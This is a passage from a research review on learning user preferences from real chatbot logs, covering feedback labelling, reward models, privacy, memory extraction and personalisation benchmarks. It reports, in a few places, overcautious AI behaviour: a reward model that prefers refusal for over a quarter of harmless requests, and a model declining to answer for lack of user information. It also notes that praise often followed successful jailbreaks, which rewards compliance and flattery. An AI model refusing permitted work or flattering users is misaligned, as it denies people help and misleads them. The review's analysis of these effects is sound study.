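The next step is to decide which follow-ups contain feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use four categories of negative feedback from earlier work (rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out and correcting it, and asking for missing information) and one for praise. They labelled 109 conversations by hand from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a website where people compare chatbots. Two of them agreed fairly well on whether a message was positive, negative or neither, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages that the humans had marked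 as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Larger models are probably better at this, but the labels in these datasets are still a model's interpretation of what a stranger wrote.

Feedback also has to be matched to the right reply. Methods usually assume that a user means the previous reply, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes go back to an earlier answer. If Mara gets a curry recipe, then a shopping list, and then writes "actually, leave out the coriander", this rule penalises the shopping list. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which a model extracts only feedback on the user's initial question and ignores small talk and new topics. The model must phrase each piece of feedback as what to do, not what to avoid. That could turn "no coriander" into "use parsley", even though Mara never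 asked for parsley.

The last step is filtering, which removes most of the users. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study led from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) dropped non-English conversations and many pasted instructions for the image generator Midjourney. They kept users with at least three conversations, enough to infer some preferences, and at most 100, because heavier use often came from a program. They also dropped conversations of more than ten turns and had a language model pick out the users who gave meaningful feedback. After filtering, one of their main training sets contained 1,268 users.

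### Why the counts range from 6% to 88%

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations. It labelled 26.51% of all messages as re-attempts with feedback, in which the user continues the same task and adds a correction or refinement, and 1.25% as praise. Another 27.07% were opening requests, which can't contain feedback on a reply. Re-attempts with feedback therefore make up about 36% of the remaining 72.93%, which are follow-ups.

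Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, found less than half of that. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to label a sample of 10,000 follow-ups as negative (17%), neutral (82%) or positive (1%). Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, used GPT-4 on an earlier version of the same log and found 27,711 dissatisfied and 8,186 satisfied messages among 628,467. The length of the conversations suggests that this total counts only user messages. If so, leaving out the 148,715 opening requests, 5.8% of follow-ups were dissatisfied and 1.7% were satisfied.

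| Study | Labeller | Follow-ups with corrective feedback | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Peng and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 17% | 1% |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 36% | 1.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | People | 88% of second messages, praise included | Rare |

Most of the spread comes from differences in how feedback is defined. Jin and colleagues showed their labeller the user's first request and the current one, but not the assistant's reply, so it could tell whether the user was still on the same task but not whether the reply had disappointed them. In one of their examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how its social classes see hoods. They count the second question as feedback because it reveals an angle the user cares about. Peng and colleagues showed their labeller the reply and told it to treat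 a follow-up question as neutral unless the user was clearly pleased or displeased.

In their manual check of 200 messages, about 14% of the neutral messages were questions related to the previous reply, or about 11% of all follow-ups. Adding these to the 17% gives roughly 28%, which closes more than half of the gap to 36%.

Conversation length accounts for some of the rest. In Jin and colleagues' data, re-attempts with feedback rise to 83% of user messages after the fifth turn, so samples with more long conversations will contain more feedback. The 34 WildChat conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand averaged about six user messages, and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward contained feedback. Liu and colleagues also define feedback broadly, counting rephrased requests and requests for more detail.

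So the 36% measures how often people keep working on a request, and the 17% measures how often they object to a reply. The 36% may be more useful for personalisation, because a user who asks for 20 more ideas and adds "make them creative" has revealed a preference without complaining. But a developer who treats every message in that count as a rejection will penalise replies that only made the user curious.

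### Making training data out of complaints

Shi and colleagues turn complaints into preference pairs by having GPT-4 write better replies. GPT-4 summarises what the user seems to want (for example, "prefers concise and direct answers"), then writes a new reply with that summary in its instructions, along with a reminder to be safe in case the preference is harmful. They label the new reply as preferred and the original as rejected. The resulting WildFeedback dataset has 20,281 samples.

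To check the pairs, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the summary as a checklist and asked it to compare the two replies in 500 samples. GPT-4 preferred the intended winner over 70% of the time when it had written that reply itself, but only about half the time when a smaller model had, so they discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this check. The test shows that GPT-4 can follow its own summary, but not that the summary was right or that the user would have liked the new reply, since nobody could ask the users.

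Peng and colleagues train on scores for single replies, so they don't need to invent a second reply. Their labeller sorts each user follow-up into one of five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They then relabel a neutral message as positive if it closely resembles a positive message from the same user within two turns, on the theory that a conversation going well is probably going well throughout. This adds about 12,310 positive examples. Users also often complain when a chatbot declines a dangerous request, and taking those complaints at face value would train a reward model to penalise justified refusals. The labeller therefore checks whether the request was harmful and the refusal justified, which corrected about 572 labels. After dropping the remaining neutral messages, they had 186,000 labelled replies.

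The four remaining levels have an order but no obvious distances between them, so the reward model learns three yes-or-no questions: is the label above 1, above 2, above 3? Let $\ell$ be the label, from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction), and $p_k$ the model's estimate of the probability that $\ell$ is greater than $k$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(\ell>k)\log p_k + \mathbb{1}(\ell\le k)\log(1-p_k)\Big],$$

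where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The score of a reply is $1 + p_1 + p_2 + p_3$. If the model is 90% sure that a reply will do better than outright rejection, 60% sure that it will get past the second level and 10% sure that the user will be fully satisfied, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, this score is an expected level of satisfaction, so one can compare it across different requests.

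The results are good but uneven. On RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether a reward model can judge content regardless of style and length, the larger WildReward model chose correctly 69.7% of the time, against 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, an older test, it scored 86.0% and beat only one of the eight. On a test of people's actual choices, it scored 62.5%, in the middle of the group. The comparison somewhat favours WildReward because it starts from Qwen3, a newer base model than the others used. A comparison between versions of WildReward is cleaner. With the same amount of data, drawing it from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

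The 572 corrected refusals make up 0.3% of the data, but removing that correction changed the smaller model's behaviour drastically.

| Smaller WildReward model | Prefers refusing a harmful request | Prefers answering a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| With the refusal correction | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without it | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the first column. The second shows a drawback of the correction, since the corrected model scores refusal higher than compliance for more than a quarter of harmless requests in this test. A few hundred labels determined how the reward model treats refusals, and those labels came from gpt-oss-120b overruling the users.

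The positive labels may also be unreliable. Peng and colleagues report that their 12,310 additions enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies about 55,000 positive examples in total, or roughly 30% of the dataset. Yet explicit praise made up only 1% of follow-ups in their sample. The labelling prompt may partly explain the gap. When a user's message is unclear, the prompt allows the model to assess the reply itself and record a good one as positive engagement, so the label would reflect the model's opinion of the reply rather than the user's.

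WildReward still pools everyone's preferences. When Peng and colleagues built a test set from real complaints, two of them went through the complaints and removed as noise any that, like Mara's objection to coriander, reflected personal preference rather than poor quality.

### Do users know something the model doesn't?

Liu and colleagues' results suggested that a good model might find the faults users complain about without seeing the complaints, which would make the complaints of little use. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each of a set of requests that had drawn complaints in the LMSYS log, one with the complaint in view and one from scratch. A reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint only 19% of the time.

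Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think the fault lies with the evaluation. They took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model write four flawed versions of each, every version with a different kind of error: swapped cause and effect, a missing crucial detail, a wrong name or number, or reversed logic. For example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Another model then tried to improve each of the 2,000 flawed answers, once with a short, casual correction from a simulated user and once without. Because the researchers knew what each error was, a judge model could check whether it was gone. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

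Finally, a judge compared the two improved answers without seeing the feedback. The last column is limited to cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, so the judge should always have preferred that version.

| Model improving the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge prefers the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
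| Small, planted errors | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Large, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Even feedback that says only "wrong" raises the large model's success on planted errors by about three percentage points. The judge may miss so many repairs because it seems to score polish highly. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback changed style more and substance less. The judge also did worst on errors that a model of similar ability had failed to fix by itself, which makes sense because a model has to detect a mistake to reward its removal.

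The experiment with planted errors is convincing, though the title overstates the result, because the large model fixed 86% of the errors without any help. The evidence from real complaints is weaker. The judge and a human annotator barely agreed on whether a revision had dealt with a real complaint (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). The earlier result also isn't fully explained by the reward model's lack of access to the complaint. When Liu and colleagues included the complaint in their reward model's input, the model preferred the answer that used it 48% of the time, up from 19% but still only a tie.

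For personalisation, the complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out matter more. They wanted feedback that would improve the answer for anyone, so they used a model to remove complaints that were subjective or specific to one user, such as asking for a pasta recipe and then saying that it should be vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample. So roughly half of the negative feedback in these logs may be personal. The study doesn't test whether that half is useful, but its argument should apply more strongly there, because even the most capable judge couldn't tell from a request for curry that Mara dislikes coriander.

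A single message can contain both a general correction and a personal preference. If Mara writes that the recipe has far too much salt and that she'd like it without coriander, the salt correction should apply to everyone and the coriander preference only to her. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) proposes splitting such messages into parts and deciding whether each part should change the model's default behaviour, apply only under certain conditions, or have no effect. Carrying out those updates is a separate problem.

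### The people who say nothing

About 59% of the conversations in WildChat consist of one request and one reply. Some of these users got what they wanted and others gave up, but the log looks the same in both cases. Even among longer conversations, Shi and colleagues found a sign of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in only 12.8%, so perhaps one conversation in twenty overall contains such a signal by their definition.

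Most users who respond are unhappy. Jin and colleagues suggest that praise is rare because satisfied users stop chatting. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same curry recipe and 900 like it. If 1% of those 900 say thank you and 30% of the other 100 complain, the log contains 9 thanks and 30 complaints. About 77% of the feedback is then negative, even though 90% of people liked the recipe.

This is hard for a developer to correct for, because different kinds of dissatisfaction probably lead to complaints at different rates. A missing ingredient is easy to point out, whereas someone who finds the assistant's tone patronising may just close the window. If people complain about a missing ingredient 30% of the time and about tone 3% of the time, the log will contain equal numbers of both complaints only when ten times as many people dislike the tone. *Feedback by Design* (2026) observes that users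 rarely give detailed feedback, and most of the usable material consists of short retries and terse remarks. A company could estimate what the silent users think by asking a random sample of them for a rating, but researchers with only a public log can't.

Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users were praising the model because a jailbreak had worked. Rewarding a model for praise can therefore teach it to comply with harmful requests, as well as to flatter.

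WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. By the end of the period studied, 49% of Copilot conversations were simple factual lookups and 12% were for writing text, compared with 17% and 55% in WildChat. More encouragingly for personalisation, individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months, so an old log may still describe its user fairly well. However, the study measured what people used the chatbot for, not what they liked in a reply.

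### One address, several people

WildChat replaces each internet address with a hash, a code that is always the same for the same address. Everyone on a university network may share an address, and one person may have different addresses at home, at work and on a phone. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation.

Hicke and Tomlinson tried to remove shared networks from WildChat-4.8M by dropping every IP address that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, or had more than 161 conversations. This removed less than 0.2% of the addresses (3,099) but about 21% of the conversations (677,000). The remaining 1.83 million addresses had 1.4 conversations each on average, so most of these "users" have no history to learn from. Hicke and Tomlinson still regard the results for individuals as much less reliable than those from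 Copilot, which identifies users by their logins and cookies. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) grouped WildChat conversations by address into 98,334 users. Only 16,573 of them wrote in English, had at least three conversations and 15 turns, and showed no sign of automated or malicious use.

Treating two people as one user causes different errors from treating one person as two. If Mara shares an address with a flatmate who puts coriander on everything, their combined record looks like one person with inconsistent tastes, and a researcher may conclude that preferences are less stable than they are. If her phone and laptop count as two users, a researcher can't link her complaint to her next recipe. Mara may also end up in both the training and test groups, which can spoil the test.

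### Permission, privacy and deletion

WildChat's users had to agree to the collection and publication of their conversations, and confirm this on a second screen, before they could start. Zhao and colleagues also ran software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details. Even so, *Trust No Bot* (2024) reports deeply personal disclosures in the published data, and its researchers alerted the dataset's maintainers. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) defends using the data on the basis of users' explicit consent, but acknowledges that sensitive details remained. Users who agreed to publication at the start may not have foreseen what they would later type.

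Linking a user's conversations makes them more useful for personalisation, but also reveals more about the user. A single anonymous question about a medical symptom doesn't identify anyone, but 50 conversations from the same address may do so by mentioning an employer, a town and a child's school. *WildVis* (2024) presents a public viewer for WildChat in which anyone can click on a hashed address and see the other conversations from it. Removing the addresses might not be enough to protect users, because the way people write prompts may be distinctive enough to help recognise them. *PromptPrint* (2026) tested this as a behavioural biometric on 1,034 WildChat users, with 20 prompts each.

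Commercial services use broader permissions. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that sharing is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, but users can switch it off in the settings and keep their history. Opting out applies only to new conversations. Sharing is off by default for business, enterprise and education customers, and for developers who build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* adds that authorised staff may read conversations for several purposes, which include improving the models if the user has not opted out.

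These defaults also mean that the data lacks most workplace conversations and those of people who care enough about privacy to find the setting. Both groups may want different things from an assistant than the users who remain.

Opting out later can't undo earlier training, and neither can deleting a conversation. A training step changes the model's numbers $\theta$ a little, in the direction that reduces the loss on the current examples:

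$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_t(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If Mara's conversation is among the examples at step $t$, it shifts a very large number of values by tiny amounts, and each later step starts from the shifted values. The model has no separate entry for Mara that someone could erase. Deleting the log removes the text from storage and leaves $\theta$ as it was. To remove the conversation's influence exactly, the company would have to return to a copy of the model saved before step $t$ and repeat the training without her. Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, try to cancel the influence more cheaply, but it is hard to verify that they have succeeded.

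The company would also have to find everything it had derived from the conversation, such as a preference pair, a reward model trained on that pair, and any later model trained with that reward model. If the conversation was in a public dataset, the company would have to reach everyone who had downloaded a copy. A written note that Mara avoids coriander, which the assistant reads when she asks for a recipe, is much easier to remove. Deleting it ends its effect on future replies, as long as nobody has trained a model on it.

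## Extracting, storing and selecting a user's preferences

A user profile is a collection of notes about one person, such as "Mara avoids coriander". Before an assistant can use a note, some process has to write it, keep it accurate and retrieve it at the right moment.

Suppose Mara gets a curry recipe and answers, "The same without coriander, please." Her message is firm evidence only that she wanted this curry without coriander. An extractor, the model that turns dialogue into notes, might record that she dislikes coriander, is allergic to it, or prefers mild food. The dislike is likely and the allergy is possible, but nothing supports the preference for mild food. She might also be cooking for a flatmate. A careful entry therefore includes her message and states how strongly it supports any conclusion drawn from it.

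| Field | Mara's entry |
|---|---|
| Preference | Leave out coriander |
| Whose | Probably Mara's own |
| Evidence | "The same without coriander, please", 3 March |
| Scope | This curry; other dishes unknown |
| Reason | Unknown (taste or allergy) |
| Confirmed by Mara | Not yet |

The reason for a preference matters because an allergy applies to every dish and a taste may not. Asking Mara one question could supply most of the missing information.

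### Extraction from LAPS dialogues

Joko and colleagues store only a category and a preference in each entry of a LAPS memory. Besides relying on GPT-4 and the workers' checks, they fine-tuned Flan-T5, a small open model from Google, to extract preferences on its own. It reads a session and answers one question per category, such as "What cuisine does the user like?"

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted preferences that are right) with recall (the share of the right preferences that the model found). On recipes, the smallest version, with 80 million parameters, scored 0.41 and the largest, with 780 million, scored 0.49. This scoring is strict because it requires the same wording, so "nothing spicy" doesn't match "no spicy food". A softer measure that compares meanings gave the largest model 0.65. On films, a model first trained on the recipe dialogues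 scored 0.432, against 0.425 for one trained on films alone, so the recipe dialogues helped only slightly.

These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's 4.5% error rate, because the workers who checked GPT-4 could accept any wording that fitted. Preferences are also fairly easy to extract from LAPS dialogues, because the assistant asks for them and users answer as themselves.

### Doubtful notes from real conversations

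In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Community Alignment) tried extraction on ordinary chats. They had Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, read the conversations of 47 WildChat users and 30 simulated users from three synthetic datasets. The model listed lasting facts and preferences, called attributes, with a reason and a confidence score for each. The researchers dropped the attributes with the lowest scores and merged near-duplicates. Three paid annotators then compared 1,983 attributes with the conversations and labelled each "makes sense", "maybe" or "doesn't make sense".

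Annotators gave one of the two doubtful labels to attributes from real conversations 22 percentage points more often than to attributes from synthetic ones, so the gap includes cases where they were only unsure. In all, they doubted 1,225 attributes, or 62% of the total, presumably because one annotator's doubt was enough to count an attribute.

GPT-5.4 sorted the 1,225 cases by cause. Overgeneralisation accounted for 53.9%, as when the extractor claimed that a user "is learning French" after a single translation request. Another 20.3% lacked visible evidence. In 16.1%, the extractor mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. In Mara's case, overgeneralisation would mean inferring a dislike of fresh herbs from one curry. If she asked for a menu for a vegan café, confusing the task with the person would mean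 recording that she is vegan.

The annotators agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.31). Because none of them was the user, they could judge whether a conversation supported a claim, but not whether the claim was true. For example, the person who wanted the translation may really have been learning French. LAPS checks this better because workers confirm their own preferences.

Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' labels to flag doubtful attributes automatically. It found 93% of the doubtful attributes in testing, but 41% of its warnings were false alarms. These do limited harm because flagged attributes go back to the extractor for revision. In a trial on 250 attributes, revision raised the average acceptance rate from 58% to above 90%.

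That is a large improvement from a check that takes little effort. But an extractor can also raise its acceptance rate by writing vaguer preferences. It could replace "is learning French" with "once asked for a French translation", which every annotator would accept but which would help with few future replies. The acceptance rate doesn't measure how many useful preferences the revision removed.

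### What ChatGPT chose to remember

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the notes that ChatGPT had made about its users. Eighty users, nearly all in Europe or the United States, obtained copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them. The copies contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the participants. ChatGPT had initiated 96% of the entries, and users had asked for the other 84. Press coverage such as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) led with the 96% figure.

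The researchers identified requests by searching the user's message for words like "remember", "save" and "forget". An instruction like "from now on, leave out coriander" contains none of these, so they would have attributed the resulting entry to ChatGPT. The true share of requested entries is probably somewhat higher than 4%, but still a minority. Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same share, 4.6%, in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, which covered 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their search covered four languages and allowed for misspellings, but also relied on keywords.

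GPT-4o, which labelled the entries for Dash and colleagues, found psychological information in 52% of them. This category is broad, and 73% of the entries in it recorded what the researchers call desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals. So about 38% of all entries held the kind of information that personalisation needs. GPT-4o also found personal data as the GDPR defines it in 28% of entries, and specially protected data, most often about health, in 7%. OpenAI's policy at the time was not to store sensitive details unless the user asked.

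GPT-4o judged that 77% of the entries directly stated or paraphrased what users had written, 14% were logical inferences, and 9% had weak or no support. One user had asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. This is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else. The study's more prominent figure of 84% measures how many of an entry's words also occur in the user's history. An entry can score well on that measure and still be wrong, because a single unsupported word, such as "likes" in the Nirvana entry, can make it false.

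Zaman and Hoque describe entries that recorded a passing complaint, such as a cough, as a lasting condition. Entries about symptoms were rare in their data (125 of the 7,051), but they show why a note needs a date. Mara will probably still dislike coriander next month, when her cough will probably be gone.

### A short profile or the whole history?

An assistant could reread Mara's old conversations before every reply instead of keeping a profile. Joko and colleagues compared the two approaches, and Joko reports the same results in the 2026 thesis. They asked Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, for recommendations, giving it the current conversation and either the full text of the user's earlier sessions or the preference memory that the trained extractor had built from those sessions.

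To score a recommendation automatically, they compared it with one that the user had accepted. Let $G$ be the set of the user's preferences that appear in the generated recommendation, and $R$ the set that appear in the accepted one, including the text of any web page it links to. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|G \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

| Subject | What the model read | Prompt length (tokens) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
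|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Full dialogues | 880 | 0.554 | 0.311 | 0.398 |
| Recipes | Preference memory | 308 | 0.470 | 0.411 | 0.438 |
| Films | Full dialogues | 957 | 0.508 | 0.364 | 0.424 |
| Films | Preference memory | 311 | 0.443 | 0.397 | 0.419 |

The memory shortened the prompt by about two thirds. With it, the model used more of the preferences that mattered, but also more that the accepted recommendation didn't reflect. For recipes, the benefit outweighed the drawback, mainly because the model tended to miss preferences from earlier sessions when it read the whole text. For films, the memory brought no overall gain, and the researchers found that it sometimes held too little to support a recommendation.

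Two experts also compared 50 pairs of recipe recommendations. They preferred the memory version's explanation 29 times and the other version's 17 times, with 4 ties. They judged the memory version's recipe better suited to the user 22 times and the other version's 18 times, with 10 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 18 would occur by chance almost two times in three, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 17 about one time in ten. The experiment supports the claim that a memory reduces the amount of text needed, but only weakly supports the claim that people get better recipes.

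The automatic measure is also poorly suited to dislikes, because it is based on matching a preference's exact words. If Mara's entry is the word "coriander" under a category for disliked ingredients, a recipe that leaves out coriander without mentioning it gets no credit. A reply that tells her the dish contains no coriander could even score lower on precision, because the accepted recipe's page would probably not mention coriander.

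### When a preference reverses

A note about a user, such as "prefers classical methods", can be true in one situation and wrong in another. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built around this problem. In one example, a researcher wants help with the wording of papers. The researcher wants to focus on classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen, because of earlier disagreements, but to embrace computational methods when it is Dr. Park, who favours them.

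Each of the 756 tests gives a model eight conversations between a simulated user and an assistant, followed by a new request. The simulated user reveals preferences gradually by complaining about replies. In a third of the tests, the history includes an opposite preference from another context. In another third, the user once held the opposite preference in the same context. The model has to state the preference that applies now, and GPT-4o compares its answer with the correct one, point by point. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

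| Model | No reversal | Opposite preference in another context | Changed over time | All tests, relevant conversations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 70.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 76.3 |

Giving the models only the conversations that shared the new request's context and preference raised their overall scores by 20 to 24 points. Finding the right context was therefore a large part of the difficulty. Kim and colleagues inspected 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that in 86% of them the model had used a preference from the wrong context. Following a known preference was much easier. GPT-4o's replies scored an average of 6.5 out of 10 for satisfying the user, which rose to 9.2 when the prompt stated the preference.

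Most of the ten models did best when the preference had changed over time, which the researchers hadn't expected. They traced this to the models' tendency to favour recent conversations, because in those tests the current preference tends to appear late in the history. The same tendency leads to errors when the latest request doesn't reflect the user's own preference, as when Mara asked for a curry for her father.

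Summaries of the earlier conversations helped weak models most. Mistral 7B gained 13 points, while the strongest models gained little and the reasoning models scored slightly lower. The advantage that Joko and colleagues found with Llama-2-7B may therefore shrink with better models. A written profile would still take less compute to process, and Mara could inspect and correct it.

CUPID can't show how often real people reverse their preferences, because a language model invented the users and the researchers required the reversals. The conversations also name the relevant person, place or tool, but Mara may not mention who is coming to dinner. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date.

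### Keeping the profile current

Suppose that a month later Mara chooses a salsa with coriander in it. The assistant should narrow her old entry to record that she avoids coriander in curry but has accepted it once in salsa. Replacing the entry with "likes coriander" would lead the assistant to suggest it in her next curry, and keeping both notes without explanation would leave it unclear which one applies. If she says instead that she has come to like coriander, the new entry should replace the old one for all dishes.

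The LAPS memory has no rule for choosing among these updates. If $P_i$ is the set of preferences from session $i$, the memory after $k$ sessions is simply

$$\mathcal{M}_k = P_1 \cup P_2 \cup \dots \cup P_k.$$

The set of stored preferences only grows, which is adequate for three sessions but not for years of use. Zhang and colleagues leave updating it to future work.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT keeps its memories of users up to date. The company launched saved memories in April 2024 and found that they tended to become outdated. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has drawn on users' past chats. A version introduced in 2026 revises memories as time passes. For example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went there in July 2026. Users can read a summary of the memory, correct it, and say which topics ChatGPT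 should bring up and when.

OpenAI also says that the older saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. Dash and colleagues found no such instruction for 96% of entries, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description. Both their study and Zaman and Hoque's examined the older system, so the figures don't apply to dreaming, which is designed to depend even less on requests.

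### Does the preference matter now?

An accurate profile still does harm if the assistant uses it at the wrong time. In the second stage of their study, Zhang and colleagues paired attributes of WildChat users with requests from a public collection. Three annotators and five language models judged whether the attribute should influence the reply in almost 4,000 of these pairs. An attribute counted as irrelevant only if the reply would be the same without it.

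Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%, two to three times as many. The models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.60) more than the annotators did (0.43), but agreement between models and annotators was lower (0.30). A developer who checked one model's choices against another's would therefore overestimate how well they matched the annotators' choices.

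Based on its results, GPT-5.4 would pick about 49 out of 100 attributes when people consider only 20 relevant, and would include 16 of those 20. Using the other 33 might make the reply worse, for example if the model works Mara's love of cycling into an explanation of compound interest.

Simple text matching did worse than the five models, which had F1 scores of 0.43 to 0.52. A method that looks for shared words scored 0.24, and one that compares meanings scored 0.38. Four requests from Mara show why matching by similarity works poorly.

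| Mara's request | Should the coriander entry affect the reply? |
|---|---|
| A Thai soup for herself tonight | Yes, although she doesn't mention coriander |
| A polite email to her landlord | No |
| A birthday curry for her father, who loves coriander, on a night when she will be out | No, although the request names coriander |
| Dinner for six, including herself | Partly: serve the coriander separately, or ask |

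The birthday curry is the hardest case for a matching method, because the entry and the request share their most distinctive word. The extractor might also wrongly record that Mara now loves coriander. A field for whose preference it is would prevent both mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues improved a small model, Qwen3-4B, by using reinforcement learning to reward it for matching the annotators' majority verdict on which user attributes were relevant. Before training, the model wrote in its reasoning that "the user is creative" should affect an explanation of modes and scales in music. Afterwards it wrote that a basic definition should stay the same whoever asks. Its precision rose from 0.27 to 0.61, and its F1 from 0.42 to 0.64, ahead of all five larger models. But recall fell from 0.94 to 0.67, so the trained model missed a third of the attributes that the annotators considered relevant.

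Whether that is a good bargain depends on the entry. Let $q$ be the probability that an entry applies to the request, $L$ the cost of ignoring it when it does, and $W$ the cost of using it when it doesn't. Using the entry is better when $qL > (1-q)W$, or

$$q > \frac{W}{L+W}.$$

Suppose putting coriander in Mara's dinner is three times as bad as leaving it out needlessly. The assistant should then leave it out whenever the chance that she will eat the dish is above 25%. If she has a dangerous allergy and including coriander is 99 times as bad as leaving it out needlessly, the threshold drops to 1%. A yes-or-no label for relevance can't capture this difference, which is another reason for the profile to record why she avoids coriander.

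Another weakness of the majority verdict as a standard is that it is again the opinion of three strangers about somebody else's reply. They can tell that coriander has nothing to do with a landlord's email, but only Mara knows whether she would mind picking it out of the dinner for six.

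## Adding preference-grounded dialogue to instruction tuning

The simplest way to use Mara's profile is to put it in the prompt. The developer adds "avoids coriander" before her request, without training the model. Training costs more and is harder to undo, so it is only worth doing if it works better than prompting.

### How well does a prompt work?

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind WildChat) built a benchmark called PrefEval, presented in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, to test whether models follow preferences that users revealed earlier in a conversation. It has 1,000 preferences on 20 topics, each paired with a request that a generic answer would probably get wrong. For example, a user who is allergic to seafood asks which Japanese dishes to try. Each preference comes in three forms: a plain statement, a choice among options that the assistant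 offers, and a passing remark in a chat about something else. This makes 3,000 pairs. The researchers insert unrelated conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M between the preference and the request. An LLM judge then checks whether the reply respects the preference and is still useful. The researchers checked 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 5% wrong.

The table gives the range of accuracy across six models from 2023 and 2024. The reminder is one added sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preference.

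| Prompt length (tokens) | Plain statement | With a reminder | Passing remark | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 62–80% | 95–99% | 19–40% | 82–93% |
| 1,000 | 18–32% | 92–99% | 7–16% | 62–96% |
| 3,000 | 10–17% | 46–99% | 6–11% | 21–93% |

Most of these models could find the preference when reminded to look for it, but rarely did so without a reminder. Newer models do better when little text separates the preference from the request. On restaurant requests with 3,000 tokens in between, OpenAI's o3 (2025) followed the preference 71% of the time without a reminder and 100% with one. At 103,000 tokens, those rates fell to 5% and 43%. Reminders also caused problems. Some models invented preferences that the user had never expressed, and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer on the grounds that it had too little information about the user.

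Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the RealPref benchmark. The benchmark has 100 synthetic users, whose preferences and conversations GPT-4.1 generated. Each user has ten preferences that the conversations reveal and three more that follow from those ten, for a total of 1,300 preferences.

Scores fell as the evidence moved from direct statements to hints spread over several sessions, and fell further as unrelated text lengthened the history. With the total fixed at 142,000 tokens, the models also did worse when three quarters of the unrelated text came after the last hint. Guo and colleagues also show that multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's ability. If Mara dislikes coriander and three of four recipes contain it, a model that knows nothing about her can still pick the fourth because it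 differs from the others. When the models had to judge one option at a time, their scores moved closer to chance.

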